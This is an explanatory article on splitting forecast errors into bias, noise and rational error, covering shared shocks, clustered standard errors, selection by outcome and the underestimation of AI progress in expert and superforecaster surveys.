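# Splitting forecast error into predictable bias and unavoidable uncertainty

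## What a forecast error is made of

A forecast error is the difference between what someone predicted and what happened. Economists, psychologists and statisticians study large numbers of these errors to learn whose forecasts to trust and to improve future ones. Much of their work depends on splitting the error into a part that was predictable when the forecaster made the forecast and a part that was not. For example, a building project might finish late both because its planner habitually allows too little time, which is predictable, and because a flood shuts the site for a month, which is not. The total delay on that one project doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

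The error is the forecast minus the outcome, F − y. A positive error is therefore an overprediction and a negative error an underprediction.

### A thousand late projects

In an invented example, a planning office forecasts that each of 1,000 projects will take 12 months. The projects take 15 months on average, with a standard deviation of 4 months, so most last between 11 and 19 months. The average error is 12 − 15 = −3 months.

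Suppose first that the office knew nothing that distinguished one project from another. Its best forecast was then 15 months for every project, because no other single number gives a smaller average squared error. Statisticians call this number a conditional expectation, which is the average outcome among all cases that share given information. It is written E(y|I), where the bar means "given" and I is the information set, everything the forecaster knew when making the forecast. It is a demanding standard for judging forecasters because it assumes they know how that information relates to outcomes on average.

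One more average is necessary. The same office, with the same facts, might produce a different forecast on another day. Write E(F|I) for the average of the forecasts that it would make on that information. Adding and subtracting the two averages gives

F − y = [E(F|I) − E(y|I)] + [F − E(F|I)] + [E(y|I) − y]

Each average appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both cancel and F − y remains. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any forecaster, good or bad, regardless of how they think.

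The bias, E(F|I) − E(y|I), is the average forecast made on some information minus the average outcome given that information. In the example it is 12 − 15 = −3 months. The noise, F − E(F|I), is a particular forecast minus the forecaster's average forecast on the same information. The office's noise is zero because it forecasts 12 months every time. The rest, E(y|I) − y, is the rational error, which even a forecaster who used the available information perfectly would make. For a project that takes 19 months, it is 15 − 19 = −4 months.

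This form of the split follows *Noise in Expectations* (2021), a study of stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings. De Silva and Thesmar write a forecast as the sum of a statistical prediction, the forecaster's private information, bias and noise. The first two terms add up to E(y|I), so subtracting the outcome from both sides gives the identity above.

The parts of a forecast error are easier to see with a coin than with a building site, because the true probabilities are known. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) imagine a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. The outcome is 1 if both tosses are heads and 0 otherwise. With no further information, the right answer is 0.25. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, a bias of 0.11. If both tosses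 are heads, the error is 0.36 − 1 = −0.64, which is 0.11 of bias plus −0.75 of rational error. Otherwise, the error is 0.36, which is the same 0.11 of bias plus 0.25 of rational error.

If a sound forecaster now sees the first toss, the forecast becomes 0.5 after a head and 0 after a tail. The forecast varies from round to round, but none of this variation is noise because it all comes from real information. The variation would be noise if the forecaster were given the result of an unrelated toss and mistook it for the real one. The forecasts would still vary between 0.5 and 0 and average 0.25, but the variation would be unrelated to the outcome.

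Whether an error counts as noise or bias depends on what the evaluator includes in I. An evaluator who counted the unrelated toss as information would find the forecast 0.25 too high after every head and 0.25 too low after every tail, and would call that bias. Noise can exist only if something outside I moved the forecast. De Silva and Thesmar accept this as a matter of definition, and mention mistakes in storing and retrieving information as one possible source of noise.

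The rational error owes its name to the economist John Muth, who proposed in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961) that firms' expectations, for the same information set, scatter around the prediction of the relevant economic theory. He added that this did not make their predictions perfect or identical. In his simplest market, producers must decide how much to make before they know how the weather will affect yields. The price they expect is right on average but wrong nearly every season, and all of the error is rational error. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, wrote the strict version as a formula in which the forecast equals the conditional expectation. He thought real forecasting was far from this because information is costly and unevenly spread.

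### Why one project is not enough

The table applies the identity to four of the office's projects.

| Project takes (months) | Forecast error | Bias | Noise | Rational error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2 | −3 | 0 | +5 |
| 12 | 0 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| 15 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | −7 | −3 | 0 | −4 |

Someone who watches a single project sees only its duration and its forecast error. The other columns depend on averages over cases this person has not observed. The error gives one equation with three unknowns, so it can't separate bias from luck. An error of −7 could come from a bias of −3 and some bad luck, no bias and a lot of bad luck, or a bias of −7 and no luck, good or bad.

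A project that finishes on time is no more informative than one that finishes late. The forecast for the project that took exactly 12 months was as biased as the others, but good luck offset the bias. Such cases need not be rare. If the durations follow a bell curve, about 23% of the projects finish within 12 months, and a manager who ran one of those could reasonably conclude that the office's forecasts were sound or even cautious.

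Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias in a single event "difficult, arguably impossible". It becomes possible with many events because noise and rational error both average to zero, under conditions that need some care, while bias does not.

Another obstacle is that the evaluator rarely knows what I contained. Zarnowitz remarks that even the forecaster would often find it hard to say. Evaluators have a record of some facts about each case that were fixed before the outcome, such as the type of project or its budget. These facts are the observable characteristics, X. The average error among cases with the same X is the conditional bias, b(X) = E(F − y|X). For the 1,000 projects, which form a single group, b(X) is −3 months.

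### Bias and variance in the squared errors

An average error of −3 months doesn't say how bad the forecasts were, since large misses in opposite directions can cancel. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of (F − y)². It splits neatly. Write each error as the group's average error plus a deviation from that average, then square the sum. The result is the squared average, the squared deviation, and a cross term that is twice the product of the two. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the cross term vanishes over the group, leaving

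mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

For the office, this is (−3)² + 4² = 9 + 16 = 25. The variance of the errors equals the variance of the durations because the forecast never changes. Bias accounts for 9 of the 25, or 36%.

The 36% is a share of the mean squared error, which is measured in squared months. The square root of that error, which is in ordinary months, is 5, and it would be 4 without the bias. Removing the bias would therefore shrink an office's typical miss by only a fifth, not by 36%.

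The formula in this form goes back to Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), who built on earlier work by the Dutch economist Henri Theil. *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* applies it to forecasts of the American economy by business economists, banks and others. The paper subtracts the forecast from the outcome, so the signs of its errors are reversed here. One set of forecasts for gross national product, covering 1953 to 1963, averaged $447.3 billion against an actual average of $458.1 billion, an error of −$10.8 billion. The squared bias made up 39.4% of the mean squared error, close to the share in the invented example.

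It is tempting to read the other term, the variance, as the part that nobody could have avoided. That is a mistake. Provided the noise is unrelated to the outcome once the information is given, and X is part of what the forecaster knew, the variance of the errors within a group is itself a sum:

variance of the errors = variance of the bias across the group + variance of the noise + variance of the rational errors

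The forecaster could have avoided all the errors except the rational ones. Suppose the office's forecasts averaged 12 months but varied around that figure with a standard deviation of 2 months, for reasons unrelated to the projects. The variance of the errors would rise from 16 to 20 and the mean squared error from 25 to 29. The additional 4 is pure noise, which an evaluator could not detect from the total variance of 20 alone.

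Juodis and Kučinskas (2023) estimate in *Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations* that noise accounts for 10% to 30% of professional forecasters' mean squared error, about as much as bias does.

Differences in bias can also be counted as variance. Suppose half of the projects at the original office, which forecasts 12 months every time, need a permit from an outside agency. Projects with a permit take 17 months on average and the others take 13. If the office knew which projects needed permits and ignored it, its bias was −5 months for those projects and −1 for the rest. The average bias is still −3, but the average *squared* bias is (25 + 1)/2 = 13 instead of 9, and the variance left within each half is 12 instead of 16. The total is still 25, but bias now accounts for 52% of it, only because the evaluator sorted the projects more finely.

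Mincer and Zarnowitz found a case of this in their own tables. Another of their forecasters of gross national product was nearly unbiased on average. The squared mean error was only 4.6% of the mean squared error, so the simple split would label more than 95% as variance. Yet these forecasts tended to be too high when they were high and too low when they were low. Using a regression of outcomes on forecasts, they found that this pattern accounted for 54.8% of the mean squared error, leaving a residual of 40.6%. Treating all the variance as bad luck would therefore have been a serious mistake, though the exact proportions deserve little weight because the series has only eleven annual forecasts and the regression was fitted to the same eleven years it explains.

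The word "noise" adds to the confusion. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives the formula as bias squared plus noise squared, and by noise he means all variability of error. This definition is harmless in his example of insurance underwriters who judge exactly the same case, because the right answer is the same for everyone and all of the variability comes from the judges. It is misleading where outcomes differ. The planning office makes the same forecast a thousand times, yet under this definition it would still have a noise term of 16.

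### Irreducible, given what?

The variance of the rational errors, which textbooks often call "irreducible", depends on what the forecaster knows. In the permit example, it is 16 for an office that cannot find out which projects need a permit and 12 for an office that can, even though the projects themselves are equally uncertain in both cases.

The same holds for any further fact that helps to predict durations. Learning more can lower the average variance within groups but cannot raise it. The 16 is therefore an upper limit on the uncertainty that would remain for somebody who knew everything knowable about the projects, but it gives little indication of how far below 16 that uncertainty is.

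Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, looked for the sources of irreducible error in predicting people's lives. They started from a contest in which hundreds of researchers had tried to predict the school grades of American children at age 15 from 12,942 survey answers that an earlier study had collected by age 9. The best algorithm scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect prediction. Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, many of which they chose because the algorithm's predictions for them were far off.

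One boy, given the pseudonym Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and an actual one of 1.75, an error of +1.40. He attended an online school and normally worked upstairs in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. In the term whose grades were being predicted, he had moved to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother eventually found out and brought him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

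No survey at age 9 could have recorded the basement, so no algorithm limited to that survey could have foreseen its effect on his grades. The effect was quite foreseeable from what his mother could have seen in the middle of the term. We can't tell from this one case how much of the 1.40 the basement explains, and the algorithm may also have been biased for boys like him. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error as the variance of outcomes among people with identical recorded features, so the only way to lower it is to change the features or the outcome. They list several sources of this error, including events that happen after the survey, facts the survey could have collected but didn't, and facts it collected too coarsely.

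Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such outcomes unpredictable, because claims that error is irreducible are "entirely conditional on information sets" and today's data may look meagre in a few decades. They reserve the word "unpredictable" for randomness that no information could ever remove, and they argue that nobody can know when only that randomness remains. They also note that the lowest achievable error depends on the question. For example, a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now.

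The two papers differ mainly over which quantity to call irreducible, since Lundberg and colleagues also say that new features would change the irreducible part. For judging a forecaster, the right quantity is the error that is irreducible given the information available, because it is unfair to blame anyone for not using facts they did not have. Yan and Rahal's warning applies to a different inference. An error decomposition does not support concluding from the leftover variance that nobody will ever predict these things better.

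### The other bias and variance

The formula for the "bias–variance tradeoff" in machine learning looks almost the same as the one above, but its terms mean something different. It applies to a model fitted to a sample of training data, where a different sample would have led to somewhat different predictions. Bias is the gap between the conditional expectation and the *average* prediction over all the training samples one might have drawn. Variance is how much the predictions vary from one training sample to the next. The variability of the outcomes themselves is a third term. There is a tradeoff because more flexible models tend to have less bias but more variance.

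The office's figure of 16 measures how much outcomes vary, so in machine-learning terms it is irreducible error rather than variance. Noise is closer to the machine-learning meaning of variance, since both describe how forecasts scatter around their own average.

A forecast can also be biased in one sense but not the other. Suppose a model trained on an unlucky sample of quick projects predicts 12 months for every project. If the same method were retrained on many fresh samples, its predictions would average 15 months, which matches the average actual duration. The method therefore has no bias in the machine-learning sense, and this model's shortfall counts as variance. But people using this one model get forecasts that are 3 months short on average, which is a bias of −3. They can remove it by adding 3 months to each forecast. The variance of the errors stays at 16, so in this case reducing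 bias does not increase variance.

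## Why averaging over many cases removes the unpredictable part

The planning office's average error of −3 months is a good estimate of its bias only if the good and bad luck in its 1,000 projects roughly averaged out. The law of iterated expectations implies that a rational forecaster's errors have a mean of zero in any group of cases the forecaster could have picked out in advance. The law of large numbers implies that the average over a sample approaches that mean as the sample grows. This holds only if the luck in different cases is largely independent, which is often not true of real forecasts.

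### Rational errors have a mean of zero

Write r for the rational error, E(y|I) − y. Among all cases with the same information I, the conditional expectation E(y|I) is a single number, so the mean of r is

E(r|I) = E(y|I) − E(y|I) = 0

An evaluator can't usually group cases by I, which is mostly unrecorded, but can group them by the observable characteristics X. This is where the law of iterated expectations comes in. It is the rule that the mean of a large group is the weighted mean of the means of its subgroups. In the permit example, the means of 17 and 13 months for the two halves give 15 months for all the projects. When the forecaster knew X, every group with the same X consists of smaller groups with the same I. The mean rational error is zero in each of those, so it is zero in the larger group too:

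E(r|X) = E[E(r|I)|X] = E[0|X] = 0

The same argument works for noise, F − E(F|I), which also has a mean of zero given I. Taking the mean of the three-part identity within a group therefore leaves

b(X) = E(F − y|X) = E[E(F|I) − E(y|I)|X]

The conditional bias is the average of the biases in the group.

The argument requires the forecaster to have known X, not just that X was fixed before the outcome. Suppose the office couldn't find out which projects needed permits, so it forecast 15 months for all of them, which was the best it could do. The average error would be 15 − 17 = −2 months for the projects that needed permits and +2 months for the others. An evaluator who later sorted the projects by their permit records would find what appear to be two opposite biases, even though the office made no mistake.

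The mean in this proof also covers every outcome that was possible when the office made its forecasts, each weighted by its probability. The office's actual projects are only one draw from those possibilities.

### From the mean to the average of a sample

If the luck on each project is independent of the luck on the others, the variances add, so the total luck in n projects has a variance of nσ², where σ² is the variance for one project. Averaging divides the total by n and its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root, σ/√n, is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample average and the mean it estimates. For the office, it is 4/√1000 = 0.13 months. An average error of −3 months therefore puts the bias between about −3.25 and −2.75 months with 95% confidence.

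An inequality named after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev turns this into the law of large numbers. The probability that the average lies more than a distance d from its mean is at most σ²/(nd²), whatever the shape of the distribution. For 1,000 projects and a distance of half a month, the limit is 16/(1,000 × 0.25) = 6.4%. It falls towards zero as n grows, for any distance however small. (If the durations follow a bell curve, the true probability is already below 0.01%.)

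Late projects don't cause early ones to follow, although people often say that the luck "cancels". The average luck shrinks because the total grows more slowly than the number of projects. The total luck in the 1,000 projects has a standard deviation of 4 × √1000 ≈ 126 months, and it would be larger still for 2,000 projects. Because the total grows with the square root of the number of projects, halving the standard error of the average takes four times as many cases.

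The projects can differ in how uncertain they are, in which case their average variance replaces σ². But a few large or erratic projects must not dominate the total. Independence between projects matters more, and evaluators can make serious mistakes by assuming it.

### When all the cases share a shock

Suppose the 1,000 projects all run through the same winter, and the winter turns out unusually wet. This is a common shock, an unforeseen event that moves many outcomes in the same direction at once. It makes the rational errors of any two projects correlated. Call the correlation ρ. The variance of the total luck now includes a covariance of ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of projects, so the variance of the average is

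[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n approaches zero, but ρ does not change. The table gives the result for ρ = 0.05, with standard errors in months.

| Projects | Standard error if independent | Standard error if ρ = 0.05 | Equivalent number of independent projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.52 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 19.6 |
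| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 20.0 |

The last column is the effective sample size, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], the number of independent cases that would give the same standard error. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. The 1,000 projects give about the same standard error as 20 independent ones, and adding another 9,000 barely reduces it.

A correlation of 0.05 is negligible on a single project. It corresponds to a shared shock with a standard deviation of 0.9 months on top of project-specific luck with a standard deviation of 3.9 months. Averaging over 1,000 projects removes nearly all of the project-specific luck but leaves the shared shock unchanged.

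The office's bias of −3 months would still be distinguishable from zero, though the 95% range widens to roughly −4.8 to −1.2 months. A smaller average error might not be distinguishable from zero. For example, an average of −1 month is eight standard errors from zero if the projects are independent, which would be overwhelming evidence of bias, but only 1.1 standard errors from zero if ρ is 0.05.

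The evaluator couldn't detect this problem from that one winter's data, because the shock is the same for every project and so doesn't add to the differences between them. The evaluator would measure a standard deviation of about 3.9 months, divide by √1000, and report a standard error of 0.12 months. The rational errors still had a mean of zero before the winter began, because the winter could equally have been dry. But the law of large numbers fails here because the sample of 1,000 projects contains only one winter.

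### Averaging over people in one period

Economists have met this problem mainly in surveys of what people expect. Chamberlain (1984), in *Panel Data*, a handbook chapter on data that follow many people through several periods, argued that if forecasters are rational, the average of their errors over many periods should converge to zero. The average across many people in one period "surely need not", because economy-wide surprises may affect all their errors.

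Chamberlain added that dividing people into subgroups doesn't avoid the problem. The average error within a subgroup should also converge to zero over many periods, but not necessarily over many people. This matters for estimating conditional bias because a shock rarely affects every group equally. In the planning example, suppose that an unexpected strike at the permit agency delays every project with a permit by 2 months and doesn't affect the others. An office with no bias would show an average error of −2 months on permit projects and zero on the rest. An evaluator would see the same pattern if the office habitually underestimated how long permits take, so they could mistake the effect of the strike for bias, and including more projects from that year would make the mistaken conclusion look more certain.

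An average error near zero in one period doesn't rule out bias either, because a shock can hide it. Even without a shock, biases in different groups can offset each other. D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2021) devised a test that uses more than the average. If people's beliefs are rational, outcomes equal those beliefs plus unpredictable luck, so outcomes should have the same mean as beliefs but be more spread out. When they applied the test to expectations about future earnings, it strongly rejected rational expectations, even though people were about right on average. The test can be extended to allow for aggregate shocks, which would otherwise shift the mean of the outcomes and make rational people look biased.

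### Separating the forecaster from the shock

With several forecasters and several periods, an evaluator can begin to tell biases and shocks apart. Davies and Lahiri (1999), in *Re-examining the Rational Expectations Hypothesis Using Panel Data on Multi-Period Forecasts*, used such data to divide errors into aggregate shocks, for which they thought nobody should hold forecasters responsible, and biases and individual errors, for which forecasters are accountable. In a simple version, the error of forecaster i in period t is

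F − y = bᵢ + sₜ + εᵢₜ

Here bᵢ is the forecaster's usual bias, sₜ is the shock shared by everyone who forecasts that outcome, and εᵢₜ is an idiosyncratic error, specific to one forecaster in one period. An unexpectedly high outcome makes sₜ negative because it leaves everyone's forecast too low.

In an invented example, three forecasters each make one forecast a year for four years. Forecaster A has a bias of +2, B of +1 and C of zero. The yearly shocks are −3, +1, +2 and 0, and for simplicity there are no idiosyncratic errors.

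| Forecaster | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +3 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| B | −2 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| C | −3 | +1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −2 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +1 |

Averaging each forecaster's errors over the years recovers that forecaster's bias, because the shocks add up to zero. (With real shocks, the average would only approach the bias over a long record.) Averaging over the forecasters in a single year doesn't remove the shock, because they all share it. The average error for year 1 is −2, the sum of an average bias of +1 and a shock of −3. An evaluator with only that year's forecasts can't distinguish this from an average bias of −2 and no shock, and might also conclude that C, the only unbiased forecaster, is the worst of the three.

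Once there are enough years to estimate the biases, subtracting the average bias from a year's average error gives that year's shock. In year 1, the average error is −2 and the average bias is +1, so the shock is −3. The idiosyncratic part is what remains of each forecaster's error after subtracting that forecaster's bias and the year's shock.

Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2015), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, worked out what happens in a model of this kind as the number of forecasters grows. They assumed that biases fade away and that idiosyncratic errors are independent across forecasters and of the shocks. The mean squared error of the average forecast then approaches

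variance of the shock + (average variance of the idiosyncratic errors)/n

This is the formula for the 1,000 projects in another form, with ρ as the shock's share of the total variance. If the shock and the idiosyncratic errors each have a variance of 1, a single forecaster has a mean squared error of 2. The average of 1,000 forecasters has a mean squared error of 1.001, because they all share a single draw of the shock. The correlation between their errors is 0.5, so averaging all 1,000 forecasts reduces the error about as much as averaging two independent ones. If the forecasters all used the same information perfectly, there would be no idiosyncratic errors, and averaging their 1,000 identical forecasts, which still share that draw, would not reduce the error at all.

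Averaging over forecasters does remove disagreement, which is what Lahiri and colleagues call the variance term in the mean squared error of one period's forecasts. In year 1 of the table, the individual squared errors average 4.67, of which 4 is the squared error of the average forecast and 0.67 is disagreement. Lahiri and colleagues applied their measures to American forecasts of inflation and output growth from 1992 to 2013 and found that systematic bias contributed little compared with shocks and idiosyncratic errors.

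The model counts any error that all the forecasters make in the same period as part of the shock, sₜ. If they all misread the same piece of news or copied the same influential forecast, their mistake would be counted as unavoidable even though they could have avoided it. The model's assessment of the forecasters would also be wrong if the typical shock stopped being zero, as can happen after a lasting change in the economy.

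A single period is still useful for comparing forecasters. Subtracting B's error from A's leaves A's forecast minus B's, because both faced the same outcome and it cancels. The first year is therefore enough to show that A forecast 1 higher than B, but not which of them was closer to being unbiased. Comparing accuracy is harder because the shock doesn't cancel when squared errors are subtracted. In year 1, A's squared error was 1 and C's was 9 only because the shock happened to offset A's bias. Timmermann and Zhu, in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, set out conditions under which an evaluator can compare accuracy using one cross-section of forecasts. Some of their tests are conditional on the shocks that occurred, so they compare how well forecasters did given those shocks, not how well they would do in general.

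### Tests that allow for correlated errors

Treating forecasts of the same outcome as independent can make rational forecasters look irrational. Suppose 30 economists answer each survey and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The true standard error of their average error is then √(1 + 29 × 0.5) = 3.9 times as large as the formula for independent cases gives. An average error that appears to be four standard errors from zero, which most researchers would regard as conclusive evidence of bias, is therefore only about one true standard error from zero.

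Most earlier studies had rejected the hypothesis that professional forecasts were rational, but Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, did not. They gave four reasons for the difference: they accounted for the correlation of errors across forecasters, used individual forecasts rather than averages, compared the forecasts with the first published data rather than later revisions, and studied professionals, who have a financial incentive to report what they really expect. The new result therefore cannot be credited entirely to better standard errors. Failing to reject rationality also does not establish it, because standard errors that account for the correlation are larger, which makes a moderate bias easy to miss.

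Evaluators now usually allow for shared shocks by using clustered standard errors. Clustering by year allows errors from the same year to be correlated in any way and treats only different years as independent. When each year has the same number of forecasts, this is nearly the same as averaging the errors within each year and using the yearly averages as the data. In the table of three forecasters, the overall average error is +1. Treating the 12 errors as independent gives a standard error of 0.62. The four yearly averages, −2, +2, +3 and +1, have a standard deviation of 2.16, which gives a standard error of 2.16/√4 = 1.08. With this larger standard error, the average of +1 goes from being some evidence of bias to very little.

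Clustering only measures the uncertainty. To reduce it, the evaluator needs more periods. Suppose the planning office's 1,000 projects had been spread evenly over ten years, each with its own independent shock, instead of all falling in one. The variance of each year's average would be 16 × (0.95/100 + 0.05) = 0.95, and averaging over ten years would cut this to 0.095. The standard error would be 0.31 months instead of 0.90, with no additional projects. Spreading projects across different places can also reduce the uncertainty if the shocks are local, as with a wet winter that affects one region but has little connection to the weather on another continent.

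Clustering standard errors by year requires a fair number of years. The estimated standard error is unreliable with four years, and it can't be estimated with one because there are no differences between years.

Periods can also overlap. Suppose that every quarter, economists forecast growth a year ahead. Two consecutive forecasts share three of the four quarters in which surprises can occur, so their errors are correlated. If the surprises in each quarter are independent and equally large, 40 quarters of such forecasts provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and an evaluator who clusters by quarter will be overconfident. Lahiri and colleagues account for this by allowing the shocks behind nearby forecasts to be correlated for as long as the forecasts overlap.

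Researchers often test for bias by regressing outcomes on forecasts rather than by averaging errors, but this can go wrong when everyone forecasts the same thing. Within one period the outcome doesn't vary, so a regression on that period's forecasts has a slope of zero however good the forecasters are. Bonham and Cohen (2001), in *To Aggregate, Pool, or Neither*, warn that regressions that pool forecasts of a common outcome can converge on the wrong answer, which better standard errors don't fix. Using the average forecast instead also fails, because forecasters have private information. According to the paper, both methods do work if the outcome drifts over time without returning to a fixed level, forecasts track it in the long run, and the relation between the two is the same for every forecaster.

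### Counting cases in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence raise the same problem, since many have missed in the same direction. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity and related technologies. Some were experts in those subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

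| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI did better than expected all four times, which suggests bias. A low probability for what happened isn't in itself a sign of bias, because even a perfect forecaster gives a low probability to any exact score.

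The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the four results are connected. We take each probability as the chance of a result at least this good. If the results were independent, the chance of all four under the superforecasters' views would be about one in 32,000. If one cause drove them all, so that the least likely result always brought the other three with it, the chance would be 2.3%, or about one in 43. For the experts, the corresponding figures are one in 500 and one in 12. The number of questions therefore means little without knowing how closely their results are connected. The 2.3% is also weaker evidence against the superforecasters' views than it looks, because even perfect forecasts should produce about one surprise of that size on the high side among the 38 questions settled.

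The four errors probably have closer to one shared cause than four independent ones, because general improvements in language models raise scores in mathematics, exams and reading together. If the correlation between the errors were 0.5, they would count as 1.6 independent cases, and at 0.8 they would count as 1.2. These correlations are illustrative, because four results from one period are far too few to estimate the real one.

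Adding more forecasters doesn't remove the unpredictable part either. The median forecast of the tournament's participants was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, as one would expect if averaging removed their individual errors, but it still missed whatever they had all failed to foresee. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, 28 years earlier than the median forecast. The size of the survey leaves little doubt that the profession expected a long wait, but a single event can't show whether that expectation was unreasonable in 2024.

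Todd also made forecasts of AI progress in 2025, which were too low. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. AI progress had recently accelerated, and the faster trend continued. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether it would, so the early forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the slower one.

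A rational forecaster can still make a long run of errors in the same direction. Suppose that ten benchmark scores will all be 70% if the fast trend continues and 30% if it doesn't, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 50% for each benchmark. If the fast trend continues, all ten forecasts will be 20 points too low. If it doesn't, all ten will be 20 points too high. The errors were certain to be in the same direction because they all depend on whether the trend continues, so ten of them are no more evidence of bias than one would be.

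Todd also admits to a different kind of error, underrating how quickly scores rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is the same size step as going from 10% to 20%. This was a mistake in using available information, so it counts as bias. Nobody could have separated it from the uncertainty about the trend using the scores alone, because both pushed the forecasts in the same direction.

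The tournament's participants overestimated progress on two climate technologies, so they did not simply underrate all new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air was 0.32 million tonnes a year in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. (The price errors are negative, but a price forecast that is too low overestimates progress.) These results do not add any cases for judging the participants' forecasts of AI.

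Forecasts made at different times are more promising. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which participants forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. With over seven months left in the year, another underestimate looked likely.

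The forecasts come from 2022, 2025 and 2026. If their errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, unbiased forecasters would have a one in eight chance of being too low all three times. But the 2025 and 2026 forecasts both concern progress up to the end of 2026, so many of the same unpredictable events affect both. With only two independent periods, the chance rises to one in four. The fact that all three forecasts were too low is therefore weak evidence of a persistent bias. The size of the errors, particularly the superforecasters', adds somewhat more evidence. The tournament's next group of questions will be settled in 2030.

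## Choosing the cases and the characteristics to condition on

Averaging removes luck only if luck doesn't affect which cases are included or how they are grouped. The evaluator must choose which cases to include and which observable characteristics, X, to group them by. A mistake in either choice can make a perfect forecaster look biased or hide a real bias.

### Facts fixed in advance and known to the forecaster

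X must be fixed before the outcome. Suppose an evaluator sorts the planning office's projects by final cost. Long projects usually cost more because crews work longer, so the expensive group would contain many projects delayed by bad luck. Even an unbiased office would seem to underpredict the durations of expensive projects and overpredict those of cheap ones. Sorting by the approved budget avoids this because the budget was set before the work began.

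Using stored records can break this rule without anyone noticing. A database may hold only the latest version of each budget, which somebody raised when the project ran late. Agencies also keep revising economic statistics. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared models of American growth and inflation, and gave each model only the data available in the quarter of the forecast. Those data ended with the previous quarter. The paper used the second published estimate as the outcome.

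The average error counts as the forecaster's mistake only if the forecaster also knew X. The office that couldn't find out which projects needed permits, for example, made no mistake. Its average errors of −2 and +2 months still show that the permit records would have reduced its mean squared error from 16 to 12, which might persuade the office to pay for access to them.

| Characteristic | Fixed before the outcome? | Known to the office? | What an average error in the group shows |
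|---|---|---|---|
| Approved budget | Yes | Yes | The office's forecasts were biased |
| Permit requirement that the office couldn't look up | Yes | No | Someone better informed could have done better |
| Final cost | No | No | Nothing about bias, because the groups differ in luck |

Facts that emerge after the forecast but before the outcome should be treated like the permit requirement. If a strike begins in the second month of a project, a forecast made in the third month should allow for it, but omitting it was not a flaw in the original forecast.

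### Why grouping by outcome misleads

People usually start asking about forecasts after something has gone badly wrong, then look at what forecasters had said about it. This groups cases by outcome, which directly breaks the first rule.

Let y = x + u, where x is what the forecaster knows and u is luck. The two are independent bell curves, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best forecast is F = x, and its average error is zero. Now take only the cases where y = 2. Knowledge and luck contribute equally to the variation in outcomes, so on average each accounts for half of the 2. The average forecast in this group is therefore 1, and the average error is −1. In general,

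E(F|y) = y × variance of x / (variance of x + variance of u)

The forecaster has made no mistake. Luck averages zero over all cases but +1 among those the evaluator picked for their high outcomes.

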